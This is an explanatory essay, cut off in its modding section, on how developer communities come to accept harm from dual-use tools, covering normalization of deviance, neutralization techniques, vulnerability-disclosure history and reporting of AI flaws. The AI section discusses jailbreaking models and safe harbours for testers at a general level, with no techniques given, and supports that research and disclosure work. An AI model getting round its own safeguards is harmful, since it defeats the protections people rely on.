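# How developer communities come to accept harm when they build dual-use AI tools

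## Dual-use tools, release norms and the ways harm becomes acceptable

A dual-use tool serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, often without any change to it. For example, a program that guesses passwords can help an administrator find the weak ones on a network or help a thief get in. People who write such programs seldom decide alone whether to release them. Most belong to communities with a release norm, which is a shared and informally enforced sense of what members may publish, in what form and to whom. In some communities, the norm obliges a member who discovers something dangerous to warn the people at risk before telling everyone else. In others, members publish tools that they know will hurt somebody and regard the harm as the user's responsibility.

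In September 2019, the programmer Seth Vargo deleted free add-ons he had written and published for the server-management software sold by Chef, his former employer. A tweet had drawn attention to Chef's contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US agency that detains and deports migrants. Vargo removed the add-ons from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and from RubyGems, which distributes packages for the Ruby programming language. Other people's software that depended on them stopped working. Ehmke (2020) recounts in *A Six-Month Retrospective on Ethical Open Source* that Chef claimed to own the code, GitHub restored it under Chef's name within hours, and the board behind RubyGems yielded to the company's lawyers. Vargo left a note citing a "moral and ethical obligation" to keep the code from evil uses. Chef's chief executive told employees that it was not "appropriate,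 practical, or within our mission" to choose among government agencies based on their projects. Ehmke campaigns for ethical limits on software and plainly sides with Vargo, but even in her account both men appealed to principle.

The code would probably have survived without Chef's lawyers because of the terms on which programmers share their work. Free software rests on Freedom 0, the principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. Free licences also let anyone fork a project, which means copying its code and developing it separately under their own rules. An author who has second thoughts can stop contributing but cannot recall copies already released. The same is true of open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Once a model is released, its maker can do little to enforce rules on the copies other people have downloaded.

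A release is so hard to undo that what a community considers acceptable beforehand matters a great deal. Members who release something harmful may not care about the harm, as outsiders tend to conclude. Or they may have drifted away from a stricter standard without noticing, hold the standard but have an excuse for breaking it, or think the standard is wrong.

### How a standard slips

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a group comes to treat departures from its own safety standard as normal because nothing bad has yet followed. She developed the idea by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Vaughan had gone to the archives expecting to find misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*,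 she says she found "something completely different", which was that NASA had consistently followed its own decision-making procedure.

The problem was in the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which investigated the 1986 loss, traced their history in detail. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, expected no hot gas to touch the rings, and that was the standard. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. Thiokol attributed the damage to holes in the putty that shielded the ring and began testing how workers laid it. The shuttle kept flying, and for more than two years no returning booster had another eroded ring in that kind of joint.

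When the erosion returned in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches gone, which left a safety margin of five thousandths of an inch. The problem report concluded that erosion was "not a constraint to future launches." After 1984 the reviewers asked how much burning a ring could stand, although under the original design any burning meant that something was wrong.

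The new limit did not hold either. In January 1985, on the coldest launch to date, gas got past a primary ring and heat reached the backup behind it. Thiokol concluded that the condition "is not desirable but is acceptable." That April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, and never sealed. In response, NASA's project manager imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's.

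A group's standard can slip without anyone thinking they are doing wrong. Something violates the standard, and somebody finds a reason why this particular violation is tolerable. When the next flight returns safely, the group takes that as evidence that the reason was sound, and the tolerated damage becomes the baseline for judging whatever happens next. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after NASA lost a second shuttle in much the same way, likens the engineers' accumulated experience to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each larger deviation. Richard Feynman, a member of the earlier commission, had compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Board disagreed because someone who plays roulette knows that death may be imminent, whereas NASA's staff took the launches one at a time, and each decision looked correct when they made it.

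Vaughan largely wrote the chapter in which the Board agrees with her, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so that agreement adds little independent support. The commission's record also contains more dissent than the word "normal" suggests. The people who made the decisions came to accept a lower standard, but some of those who understood the joint best never did. A NASA engineer called leaving the joint unchanged "unacceptable" in 1977. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, wrote that the company had "mistakenly accepted" the problem and warned of deaths.

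It is unclear how widely Vaughan's idea applies. In *System Effects*, she attributes the slide partly to features of the one hierarchical agency she studied. Budgets and schedules rewarded launching. Senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information, so each review confirmed the one before. Employees believed that by following every rule they had done everything possible for safety. Vaughan sees the same pattern in drug use among professional athletes, the abuse of prisoners by the US military in Iraq and the collapse of the energy company Enron. Writers on AI safety have since applied her phrase to AI agents. But a few hundred volunteers on a chat server have no design specification, no sign-off and often no written rules, and it isn't obvious that a group can depart from a standard it never wrote down.

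Parts of the mechanism could still apply to developer communities, because they don't require a hierarchy. Vaughan describes how a first decision, if nothing goes visibly wrong, becomes the precedent for the next, and how newcomers who object learn that "this is the way we do it here." But members who dislike a project's rules can also fork it and set their own, which has no counterpart at NASA. The standard in each group may then shift because members have moved between groups, even if no one has changed their mind.

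Developers also get different feedback than NASA did. NASA recovered its boosters and could measure the O-rings. A developer who publishes a tool sees download counts and bug reports, but the people the tool injures usually have no account on the project. A lack of complaints from them is much weaker evidence of safety than a recovered booster, though a developer may find it just as reassuring.

### How people break a standard they hold

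On Vaughan's account, NASA's managers thought they were within the rules, but other people break rules knowingly. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, asked how people can do this. They were writing about juvenile delinquents, and they rejected the theory that delinquents have a morality of their own in which crime is good. They reasoned that delinquents with such a morality would feel no shame when caught, yet many did. Many also admired honest people and thought it wrong to harm certain victims, for example by stealing from friends or vandalizing a church of their own faith. This suggested that they believed in the rules they broke.

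Sykes and Matza's explanation starts from the exceptions to ordinary rules. Soldiers may kill in combat, for example, and the law excuses people who acted in self-defence or under compulsion. Delinquents extend these exceptions to cover their own acts. An exception extended this way is a neutralization, a justification that lets people break a norm they still hold. Sykes and Matza sorted the neutralizations they found into five types.

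The most familiar is denial of responsibility, in which the offender blames accident or outside forces. A developer can say that he only wrote the code. One developer of a face-swapping program told the researcher David Gray Widder that "I cannot stop people" from misusing it, a remark Widder quotes in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* The remark is true, though it may also be an excuse. In denial of injury, the offender admits the act but disputes the harm, as when a car thief talks of "borrowing." Somebody who writes a program to copy social media profiles in bulk can similarly argue that the profiles were already public and nobody lost anything.

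Denial of the victim comes in two forms. An offender may claim that the victim deserved the harm, as a hacker might say of a company that ignored a security hole for a year before he published a working attack. Or the victim may be so distant, unknown or abstract that the offender hardly thinks of them. Sykes and Matza associated this second form with property crimes, but it applies at least as well to software, since a tool's developer may live far from the people it hurts and never meet them.

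In condemnation of the condemners, people answer criticism by pointing to the critics' own faults. For example, the maker of a phone-tracking program might answer a journalist's question about stalkers by saying that the journalist's newspaper tracks its readers too. The last type is the appeal to higher loyalties, in which people put a duty to friends above a duty to everyone else. A forum moderator makes this appeal by keeping quiet about a member's tool that is helping blackmailers, on the grounds that members don't inform on one another.

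Sykes and Matza held that delinquents justify a crime before committing it, and that the justification makes the crime possible. The main objection is that the justification may come only afterward, as a protection from blame, which is how most people think of rationalization. In that case, the theory explains how delinquents talk about crime rather than why they commit it. Sykes and Matza's evidence did not settle the point. By their own description, much of their evidence on guilt was clinical or impressionistic, and an excuse offered after an arrest reveals little about what the person was thinking beforehand.

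Later research has not settled the question of timing either. According to Kaptein and van Helvoort's *A Model of Neutralization Techniques* (2018), Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes judged in a 2005 review that the difference between justifying beforehand and justifying afterwards was the theory's most significant stumbling point. They also warned that the techniques overlap, which may be one reason why studies of them disagree. Kaptein and van Helvoort tackled the overlap by collecting 1,251 justifications from the literature and sorting them into four groups: distorting the facts, negating the norm, blaming circumstances and blaming one's own weakness. Nine other people sorted thirty of the examples into the model's sixty finest categories and matched Kaptein and van Helvoort's choices 85 percent of the time, so people can classify excuses fairly consistently. The exercise doesn't help with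 the question of timing, because Kaptein and van Helvoort chose to treat prior and later justifications alike.

*Techniques of Neutralization*, by Copes and Maruna, describes more direct evidence from studies that followed adolescents over time. Some adolescents accepted such justifications more readily than others, and these differences stayed fairly stable through adolescence. This favours Sykes and Matza's view a little, because beliefs that last for years are there before any particular offence, but earlier offences could have produced those beliefs.

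The objection is somewhat weaker for software, because developers release the same thing repeatedly. An excuse that somebody thinks up after version 1.0 already exists before version 1.1. Neutralization may therefore explain why people continue, whatever made them start. Programmers also argue in public, on forums and in dated project logs, so an investigator can sometimes check whether the excuse or the release came first.

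### The case for unrestricted release

People need an excuse only for breaking a rule they accept. Many programmers who publish without restrictions accept a different rule, often called the hacker ethic, which has more moral content than outsiders tend to recognize. "Hacker" here has its older meaning of an enthusiast who loves to take systems apart and improve them.

The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman began fieldwork among free-software developers in San Francisco in 2000. Her book *Coding Freedom* describes a group committed to free speech, open access to knowledge, transparency and judging people by their work. She uses the term "productive freedom" for the institutions, legal devices and moral codes that hackers have built so that they can independently improve on one another's work and sharpen their own skills. Debian, a free operating system, has a constitution and a "social contract,"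 for example.

Coleman saw what these commitments meant in practice on August 29, 2001, when about fifty programmers marched through San Francisco for Dmitry Sklyarov. The FBI had arrested Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, as he left a hacker conference in Las Vegas, over a program that converted Adobe's electronic books into ordinary PDF files, breaking their copy protection. The program was clearly dual-use. The owner of a book could use it to read the book on another device, and a pirate could use it to make copies. Sklyarov faced up to 25 years in prison. The marchers carried signs reading "Code Is Speech," an idea that Coleman found had hardly appeared in print before the early 1990s. Within about a decade it was becoming common sense among hackers, largely in resistance to the spread of copyright and patent law.

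In *Two Bits*, Kelty (2008) gives the political side of the argument. He calls free-software programmers a "recursive public," a group that builds and maintains the networks, programs and licences through which it meets. Because the group owns these, it can act as a check on governments and corporations, and Kelty credits its practices with keeping the internet a single network when powerful institutions had reasons to break it up. A rule that let someone decide who may run which program would put that independence at risk. Kelty also observes that "geeks," his word for them, mostly acquire an ideology by taking part rather than starting with one.

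If Kelty is right, newcomers share, patch and fork code for some time before they hear any argument for doing so. The conviction they form is sincere, but it developed in disputes with opponents like Adobe, which can defend themselves. It may be a poorer guide when the person harmed is a private individual with no lawyer.

The Free Software Foundation, which promotes software freedom, opposes even licence terms that forbid using a program for torture. According to Widder, the foundation argues that such a term would be unenforceable, and that if it could be enforced, other authors would add their own prohibitions, such as against war or meat production, until nobody could comply with them all and users went back to proprietary software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, accepts that "giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom,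 too."

Ehmke rejects that conclusion. Within days of Vargo's deletion she published the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses of a program that violate the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In March 2020 she and an ally stood for the board of the Open Source Initiative on this platform. They lost, with 35 percent of the voting members supporting them by her count. Widder partly shares her view. He concedes that a licence will not deter an anonymous user who makes fake pornography, but he points out that corporate lawyers do read licences. He argues that a measure that makes some harmful uses rarer or harder may be worth having even if it cannot stop them all. Everyone in this argument thinks torture is wrong, but they disagree about whether a licence would prevent any of it and whether developers should get to choose who uses their software.

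### Telling them apart

Any of these histories can lead developers to release a harmful tool without apology, and each calls for a different response. Developers whose standards have slipped need someone to show them how far they have moved, while those with an excuse may need to meet someone they have hurt. Neither response will do much for a programmer who has considered the harm and believes that restrictions would cause more. He needs to hear a better argument, though he may be right.

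The best evidence for a slip is a dated record of an earlier, stricter standard, followed by a series of exceptions in which the group compared each new case with the last one it had accepted. Open argument during that period counts against a pure slip, though Boisjoly's memo shows that it doesn't rule one out. Later reactions can also be evidence, because people who have drifted are often appalled when they see what they had come to accept. At a NASA lunch Vaughan attended after the Columbia disaster, one woman burst into tears and told her, "I can't believe we did this again."

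Someone who makes excuses for harm already knows it is wrong, and his inconsistency can reveal this. Sykes and Matza took delinquents' careful choice of victims as a sign that the delinquents knew their acts were wrong. A developer gives the same sign if he releases a tool for use on strangers but objects when someone uses it on a friend. People also tend to switch excuses when one fails. If a developer says his tool hurts nobody, then blames the user when shown someone it has hurt, his first claim was probably not his reason for releasing it.

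Someone who honestly disagrees ought to hold the principle consistently. He states it before he has anything to defend, applies it even to cases that embarrass him, as the Free Software Foundation does with torture, and gives something up for it. Indignation alone is a poor test of sincerity. Sykes and Matza expected true believers, such as conscientious objectors, to meet punishment with indignation rather than guilt, but some delinquents were also indignant, mostly at their bad luck in getting caught. Attacking one's critics is one of the neutralizations Sykes and Matza list.

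One way of accepting harm can also lead to another. An excuse that nobody challenges can become a custom, and newcomers who learn the custom don't feel they are breaking a norm. A principle that one programmer has thought through can be repeated word for word by another as an excuse. We can't tell from a developer's words whether he means it when he cites Freedom 0. Better evidence is what he did the last time the principle protected a use he hated.

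## Security hackers: from publishing exploits to coordinated disclosure

Hackers who look for security flaws have argued for more than thirty years about what they may publish. They call such a flaw a vulnerability, and they call a program that takes advantage of it an exploit. Exploits are dual-use because administrators also run them to test their own servers.

Many hackers of the 1990s believed in full disclosure, which means publishing the details of a flaw to everyone at once, whether or not a fix exists. Most security researchers now practise coordinated disclosure, also called responsible disclosure, which means telling the maker of the flawed product first and publishing once a fix is out or a deadline has passed. The change took roughly a decade, and both hackers and software companies made concessions.

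### Out of the closed circles

Gabriella Coleman, an anthropologist of free software, and the researcher Matt Goerzen trace this change in *Wearing Many Hats* (2022), using dozens of interviews and archives from the period. According to their shorter essay, *Hacking Security*, hackers in the 1980s traded break-in techniques on dial-up bulletin boards and kept what they knew among themselves. Some joined secret societies that competed to control the most computers. Administrators who wanted to learn how intruders were getting in could lurk on the same boards, as many did, or wait for a bulletin from the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT's bulletins were vague and sometimes left out the details.

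On November 5, 1993, Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list for vulnerabilities. He wrote in his welcome message that the list was for preventing the use of security holes and was "not intended to be about cracking systems." Nobody screened the posts at first, so news of a flaw reached NASA employees and underground hackers at the same time. According to Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs*, an abridged version of their report, the first archived post discussed a recent CERT bulletin. A mathematician in Florida thanked the post's author for telling him exactly what he wanted to know "without a bunch of legal noise."

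Even Bugtraq, where people could publish a way into thousands of machines, had limits. Chasin began moderating it in June 1995, at first because of the chatter, and in later years moderation also kept out stolen credit card numbers and exploits with malicious code hidden inside them. Its members distinguished knowledge about systems, which they thought belonged to everyone, from the means of robbing a particular person.

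Some hackers reported flaws privately to the companies responsible. The companies often called the flaws "theoretical" and told customers that the only danger came from hackers. The L0pht, a Boston group, responded with a motto that promised to make the theoretical practical. In March 1997 Jeremy Allison, a free-software developer, released pwdump, which let anyone with administrator's access to a Windows NT machine copy its scrambled passwords into a file. Microsoft replied that this was "not a security flaw" and merely showed why customers should protect their administrator accounts. The L0pht followed with a tool that recovered passwords from Windows systems. Another group, the Cult of the Dead Cow, released Back Orifice, which let a person of modest skill take control of somebody else's Windows computer.

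When Microsoft attacked the release of Back Orifice in 1998, a member of the group known as Deth Veggie publicly asked whether the release had been immoral. He answered that Microsoft would love its customers to think so, because the company could then avoid responsibility for selling "a digital sieve." Sykes and Matza call this kind of argument condemnation of the condemners. It is more justified here than in most examples, because the dispute was about Microsoft's conduct and the hackers were trying to change it. But it does not justify the harm to a home computer owner who had no part in the dispute and whom a stranger spies on with Back Orifice.

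Hackers also wanted jobs. One told Goerzen and Coleman that he began using his given name alongside his handle so that he could take credit for his work. Hackers who worked within the law called themselves white hats, and those who didn't were black hats. Peiter Zatko of the L0pht met executives and elected officials, though after a dinner with Microsoft employees in Las Vegas in 1997 he complained that "they were so not getting it." In 2000 the L0pht merged with a security company, @stake. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company was hiring its former critics. Hackers who put their names on their posts and hoped for a salary had reputations to lose, which gave the new profession leverage over its members that the underground never had.

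Goerzen and Coleman credit the hackers' campaign with much of the change at Microsoft. In *Wearing Many Hats*, a blog post named after their report, Shostack says he was present for much of this history and thinks they captured it well. But Goerzen and Coleman's account of Microsoft's stonewalling comes from hackers. Microsoft was also under pressure from computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, which did billions of dollars of damage in the year before Gates's declaration.

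In the early 2000s, a loose movement of hackers called "anti-security" held that only the underground should know how exploits worked. Like Microsoft, its members opposed publishing exploits, but they did not want the flaws fixed. Some broke into white hats' computers so often that security professionals came to regard being hacked as a rite of passage.

### Two cases, for and against

The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007) that a vulnerability mostly hurts a product's users and does little harm to the company that sells it. The company therefore treats the flaw as a public relations problem. If a researcher reports it privately, the company has no such problem and does nothing. If the researcher announces it without details, the company denies that it is real. Only publishing complete details forces a repair,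 because anyone can then check them, and he calls full disclosure "the only reason vendors routinely patch their systems." Schneier adds that attackers find flaws without help, so silence leaves customers exposed while they believe they are safe.

Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, argued against publishing exploits in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, published in October 2001. He named five worms from the preceding year, Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. Each exploited a vulnerability for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions. The worms used the same techniques as the instructions and in some cases identical code, down to the file names. Culp agreed that administrators need to know which products are at risk and how to protect them, but argued that they can install a fix without knowing how the attack works, just as a person can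 take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache.

Culp also argued that publishing exploits had not spurred people to defend themselves, as it was supposed to. Patches for these flaws had existed for as much as a year, but few people had installed them. He warned that companies would stop discussing flaws if open discussion always led to attacks. He thought it better not to build a testing tool if a researcher could not make it safe in the wrong hands.

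Schneier (2001), in *Full Disclosure*, replied the next month that Microsoft was "leading the charge" to restrict information about vulnerabilities. Both men had a point, partly because they were worried about different failures. Schneier was worried about companies that would not write a patch, and the pwdump episode fits his account. Culp was worried about customers who had not installed one, and a published exploit endangered them however quickly the company had released the patch. Culp's evidence is firmer. The matching file names show that worm writers copied published work, but not how many could have written their worms without it, and Culp granted that some were "quite smart." Schneier offered a history of vendors' behaviour without a comparison group. Neither estimated whether publication prevented more break-ins than it caused.

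Coordinated disclosure was a compromise between secrecy and full disclosure. A researcher tells the company about a flaw and gives it time to fix it before publishing. Schneier thought this was a good idea, but one that works "only as long as full disclosure is the threat."

### The terms of the compromise

A threat to publish a flaw needs a deadline, and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, has been among the strictest about deadlines. From 2021 it gave companies 90 days to fix a flaw, plus another 30 for customers to install the fix. In July 2025 it began to announce, within about a week of each report, which company had received one. Willis (2025) explained that a chip manufacturer may finish a patch long before the companies that use its chips pass it on to their customers. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page shows, for example,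 that the team told Apple about a flaw in macOS on October 30, 2026, and that the 90 days expire on January 28, 2027. The entry gives attackers almost no useful information, but it lets anyone check whether the deadline has passed.

Coordinating bodies help when a researcher gets no answer or when a flaw affects many companies. CERT, which once said so little about flaws that readers turned to Bugtraq, became one of these bodies. Coordinating disclosure is tedious because vendors accept reports in different ways. Light Blue Touchpaper (2022), a blog by security researchers, describes one vendor that wants a web form, another that uses an outside platform and a third that prefers email, while many open-source projects have no process for handling confidential reports.

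Companies also began to pay hackers for reporting flaws under published rules. Many of these programs, known as bug bounties, include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, limits the promise on its *Safe Harbor* page to people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith. GitHub tells researchers that its promise cannot bind anyone else and advises them to ask before doing anything doubtful. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would stop seeking charges against good-faith researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*. Hackers had campaigned for years for that assurance.

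China replaced the bargain with a law. Since September 2021, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a company must report a vulnerability in its product to a government ministry within two days. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available or share them with any foreign organization except the maker. This protects customers from early publication, but it also prevents researchers from threatening to publish when a company is slow to fix a flaw, a threat Schneier thought essential.

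### What researchers said they did

The best evidence of the norm in practice comes from two online surveys by a working group. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, convened the group after September 2015. NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports 414 responses from security researchers and 285 from companies that make or operate technology. About half of the researchers worked independently, and just over half were in the United States.

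Of the researchers surveyed, 92 percent usually reported flaws to the company or to a third party such as a coordinator, 4 percent usually went public first, and 4 percent usually told nobody. The 92 percent is almost certainly too high for hackers as a whole, partly because those who sold exploits to criminals had little reason to respond. The working group also recruited through the press, social media and its own contacts, and warned that respondents probably already had experience with disclosure.

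More than a quarter of the researchers had at some point published a flaw because a company missed a deadline, and another 20 percent had seriously considered it. Nearly all expected to hear when the company had fixed the flaw, but only 58 percent had been told. Far more expected regular communication (70 percent) than payment (15 percent). Among those who wanted some deadline, only 18 percent thought it should hold regardless of the circumstances. Most of the researchers had accepted coordinated disclosure, and those who departed from it often did so because they felt the company had already failed to do its part.

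When asked what made them hesitate before reporting, sixty percent of respondents cited the threat of legal action, but the same respondents overwhelmingly reported anyway. The working group concluded that legal fear was not a barrier in itself but might push researchers away from their usual choice. The survey can't show how many people were too afraid to report at all, because they were among the least likely to answer it.

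Most of the companies with mature procedures had a dedicated way to receive reports and act on them, while the other group had adopted at most one of the recommended practices. Fewer than one in five of the mature companies paid bounties. Four in five said they had a policy because their customers cared about security, and two-thirds called it a social responsibility. The working group could not tell whether companies felt this responsibility before they adopted the policy or came to feel it later as a justification. Research on neutralization has the same difficulty establishing which came first.

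### Four days, then thirty hours

A 2025 case shows how coordinated disclosure works and where it is under strain. On November 29, Lachlan Davidson privately told Meta about a flaw in React, a code library used by many websites. The flaw let an outsider run commands on a vulnerable server, and it scored 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale. Four days later, on December 3, the React team and Vercel, a company whose web software was also affected, announced the flaw and released patches together. By then, Davidson had published nothing that would help an attacker.

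Attackers began scanning and attempting break-ins within hours of the announcement, according to the *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Davidson writes in *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) that a working public exploit began to circulate after about 30 hours, and that he released his own several hours later. Cloudflare caused a widespread outage while trying to shield its customers, according to Security Boulevard's *Cloudflare Forces Widespread Outage to Mitigate Exploitation of Maximum Severity Vulnerability* (2025). Jones writes in *React2Shell Reflections* (2026) that when the security company Darktrace put a decoy server online to watch the attacks, it saw activity within two minutes.

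Davidson's decision to publish rests on the already-available argument, the claim that a release does no added harm because others have released, or will release, something equivalent. The argument was unusually strong in his case because he knew how to attack the servers before almost anyone else did, yet waited to publish until a stranger's working exploit was circulating. Developers more often make the argument about a release they only expect from someone else.

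Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, and AI models have made this much faster. On November 13, 2026, Project Zero responded by abolishing its extra 30 days. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the team would now publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the company had fixed it. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. The team had also begun to find several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and could no longer negotiate over each one.

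Project Zero is shortening the disclosure period in stages because the companies it consulted warned against a sudden cut. They said it would expose customers to unfixed flaws. They also feared that engineers would rush to fix the flaws with the nearest deadlines before more serious ones, and that companies that couldn't keep up would stop trying.

Three days later the AI company Anthropic cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the reason as rediscovery, meaning that if one model can find a flaw, another probably will too. The announcement also disclosed that some serious flaws had already passed the old 90-day deadline unpublished. Anthropic gave the maintainers another 30 days. Patience with unpaid volunteers is easy to defend,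 but a company that regularly forgives missed deadlines is no longer making the threat that Schneier described. Disclosing the exceptions and setting a new date may at least keep them from becoming routine.

In late October, before either announcement, Fox (2026) argued in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI should not override a process that depends on people and trust. She was writing for Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses. The two sides disagree about which customers are in more danger, those whose supplier is slow or those whose supplier is working on a fix and needs another month.

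### Attack tools and GitHub's rules

Coordinated disclosure settles only when to tell the public about a flaw. Security researchers still disagree about whether to release ready-to-use attack tools such as Back Orifice.

The debate over publishing exploits moved to GitHub along with the hackers. Bugtraq stopped approving posts in July 2019, and Jericho (2021), in *Saving Bugtraq*, recalls that few people minded, because researchers had plenty of other outlets and increasingly published on GitHub. In March 2021 Nguyen Jang, a researcher in Vietnam, posted code on GitHub that exploited flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's mail-server software. Microsoft had released patches about a week earlier, but attackers were already breaking into tens of thousands of servers. GitHub removed the code within hours, saying that attackers were actively exploiting the flaws. Many researchers suspected GitHub of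 protecting Microsoft, which owns it, because it hosted plenty of exploits for other companies' products.

GitHub asked for comments and published new rules that June. The rules explicitly allow dual-use security tools and exploits published for research, but forbid using GitHub to directly support an attack, for example by hosting files that malware downloads. GitHub kept the right to restrict a file during a widespread attack that relies on its servers, and added a way to appeal. On a plain reading, Jang's code could have stayed up under these rules, because attackers would have copied it and run it elsewhere. GitHub had accepted the researchers' position on what they could publish and limited its own responsibility to what happens on its own servers.

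Whether that was the right outcome depends partly on how much criminals gain from public exploits, and the evidence is thin. Amazon's security staff, quoted in Security Boulevard, say attackers routinely use public exploits within hours or days. The worms Culp cited also suggest that attackers benefit from them. But in the React case, attackers were probing servers on the first day, before a working exploit was public, so withholding the code would not have prevented the first attempts. Publication may still have helped less skilled attackers a good deal, since they can use an exploit but can't derive one from a patch. Counts of attempts don't show how many succeeded, or how many break-ins happened only because someone published an exploit.

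### Flaws in AI models

People who test AI models have since asked for the same protections that security researchers won. In July 2023 leading AI companies pledged at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later few had kept the promise, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Companies' terms of use forbade much of the testing. Researchers who tried to jailbreak a model, or prompt it to do something its maker had trained it to refuse, risked losing their accounts or being sued. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, as Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* recounts.

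Companies that adopt the safe harbor HackerOne (2026) offered in January promise not to sue good-faith testers of their AI systems, and to support them if somebody else does. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's 2022 policy does not necessarily cover all AI research, so for some of this work a company's voluntary promise may be the clearest protection.

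Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies that make AI products receive reports of flaws. Thirty-six percent had no channel for them. About a decade earlier, the share was 94 percent among the world's 2,000 largest public companies, according to a HackerOne figure cited by NTIA, though the two groups are very different. The larger gap is in what the channels accept. Only 18 percent of the companies mentioned AI flaws. Those that did nearly always welcomed reports of familiar security failures, such as one customer reading another's data, but only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. Yet most publicly recorded incidents involving these companies' AI concerned harmful content, the kind of output a jailbreak produces.

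Anyone who does want to report such a flaw may not know where to send it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve reporting systems and draws on consultations with 49 experts. One form had 7 fields and another had 53, and three of the twelve systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers didn't know the channels existed, and some posted their jailbreaks on social media. A trick that works on one company's model often works on its competitors' models too, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that companies share reports, so the finder has to contact each one. They judge AI flaw reporting to be "decades behind" software flaw reporting. They propose a single form that sends a report to every company and coordinator the finder selects. They tested prototypes with researchers who had real flaws to report, but have not yet measured whether the form leads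 to more reports or faster repairs.

Even with a better reporting form, some flaws may be impossible to patch. Google excludes jailbreaks from its security bounties partly because "fully mitigating" them may be "completely infeasible," Piao and colleagues report, and OpenAI says some problems "cannot be fixed directly." A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a company that could fix a flaw but would prefer not to. If no repair is possible, customers are as exposed after 90 days of silence as on the first day, and attackers learn more from publication than anyone else does. A hospital or a bank may still learn from it not to rely on the model.

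Outsiders should still be a little suspicious of the claim that a flaw "cannot be fixed." Eight companies in the sample turned away AI reports for lack of demonstrated impact, much as vendors in the 1990s called flaws theoretical. Some of those earlier flaws proved fixable once customers were angry enough. A few companies take jailbreaks seriously, and Piao and colleagues quote one bounty program that exists mainly to find universal jailbreaks. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also add a filter or withdraw a feature without asking its customers to install anything.

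With an open-weight model, the maker loses that option too, because a safer version does not replace the copies already downloaded. Ordinary software can also go unpatched, as Culp's servers showed, but the owner of an unpatched server is the likely victim and so has a strong reason to install the fix, while someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has a strong reason to keep the old version. Even if the finder of a flaw warns the maker and waits 90 days before publishing, the people most dangerous to others will still be running the same model.

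Some harm involves no software flaw. Goerzen and Coleman report that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, told the audience at a security conference in August 2019 that their whole field dealt with only the small tip of a triangle. The rest was abuse, which he defined as "the technically correct use of the products we build, to cause harm." He thought abuse accounted for the vast majority of the suffering that technology causes. Coordinated disclosure grew out of a quarrel between hackers and companies over defects, which usually injured the companies' customers, who could take their business elsewhere. A woman whose face a stranger has put into a pornographic video was never a customer of the program's developer, and the program worked as designed.

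## Game modders: cheats, attacks for hire and cloned voices

Modding means altering a video game or adding to it, and most of it harms no one. Modders fix bugs, redraw landscapes and write new stories. In October 2026 Bethesda, the publisher of Fallout 4, endorsed *FEVer Dreams*, a free expansion that fans had made with two of the game's original actors, according to GAMINGbible's *Fallout 4 expansion endorsed by Bethesda* (2026).

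A few people in and around game modding have built things that hurt others. Some sold attacks that knock players offline. More recently, others cloned actors' voices for sexual scenes the actors had never agreed to perform.

### Credit, permission and unpaid work

Modders seldom earn much money from their work, although it can keep a company's game selling for years. The media scholar Julian Kücklich called this "playbour" in 2005, because the modder is playing while the company gets free labour. Modders can earn a reputation, but they lose it if somebody else uploads the work as their own.

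Nexus Mods, the largest site for sharing mods, therefore protects authors strictly. Under its *File Submission Guidelines*, uploading another user's work without permission is "strictly prohibited," even if the uploader credits the author. If the author hasn't mentioned reuse, other modders must assume that they need permission. The site accepted paid mods only on condition that they did not damage free modding, according to PC Gamer's *World's biggest modding site announces new paid mods policies*.

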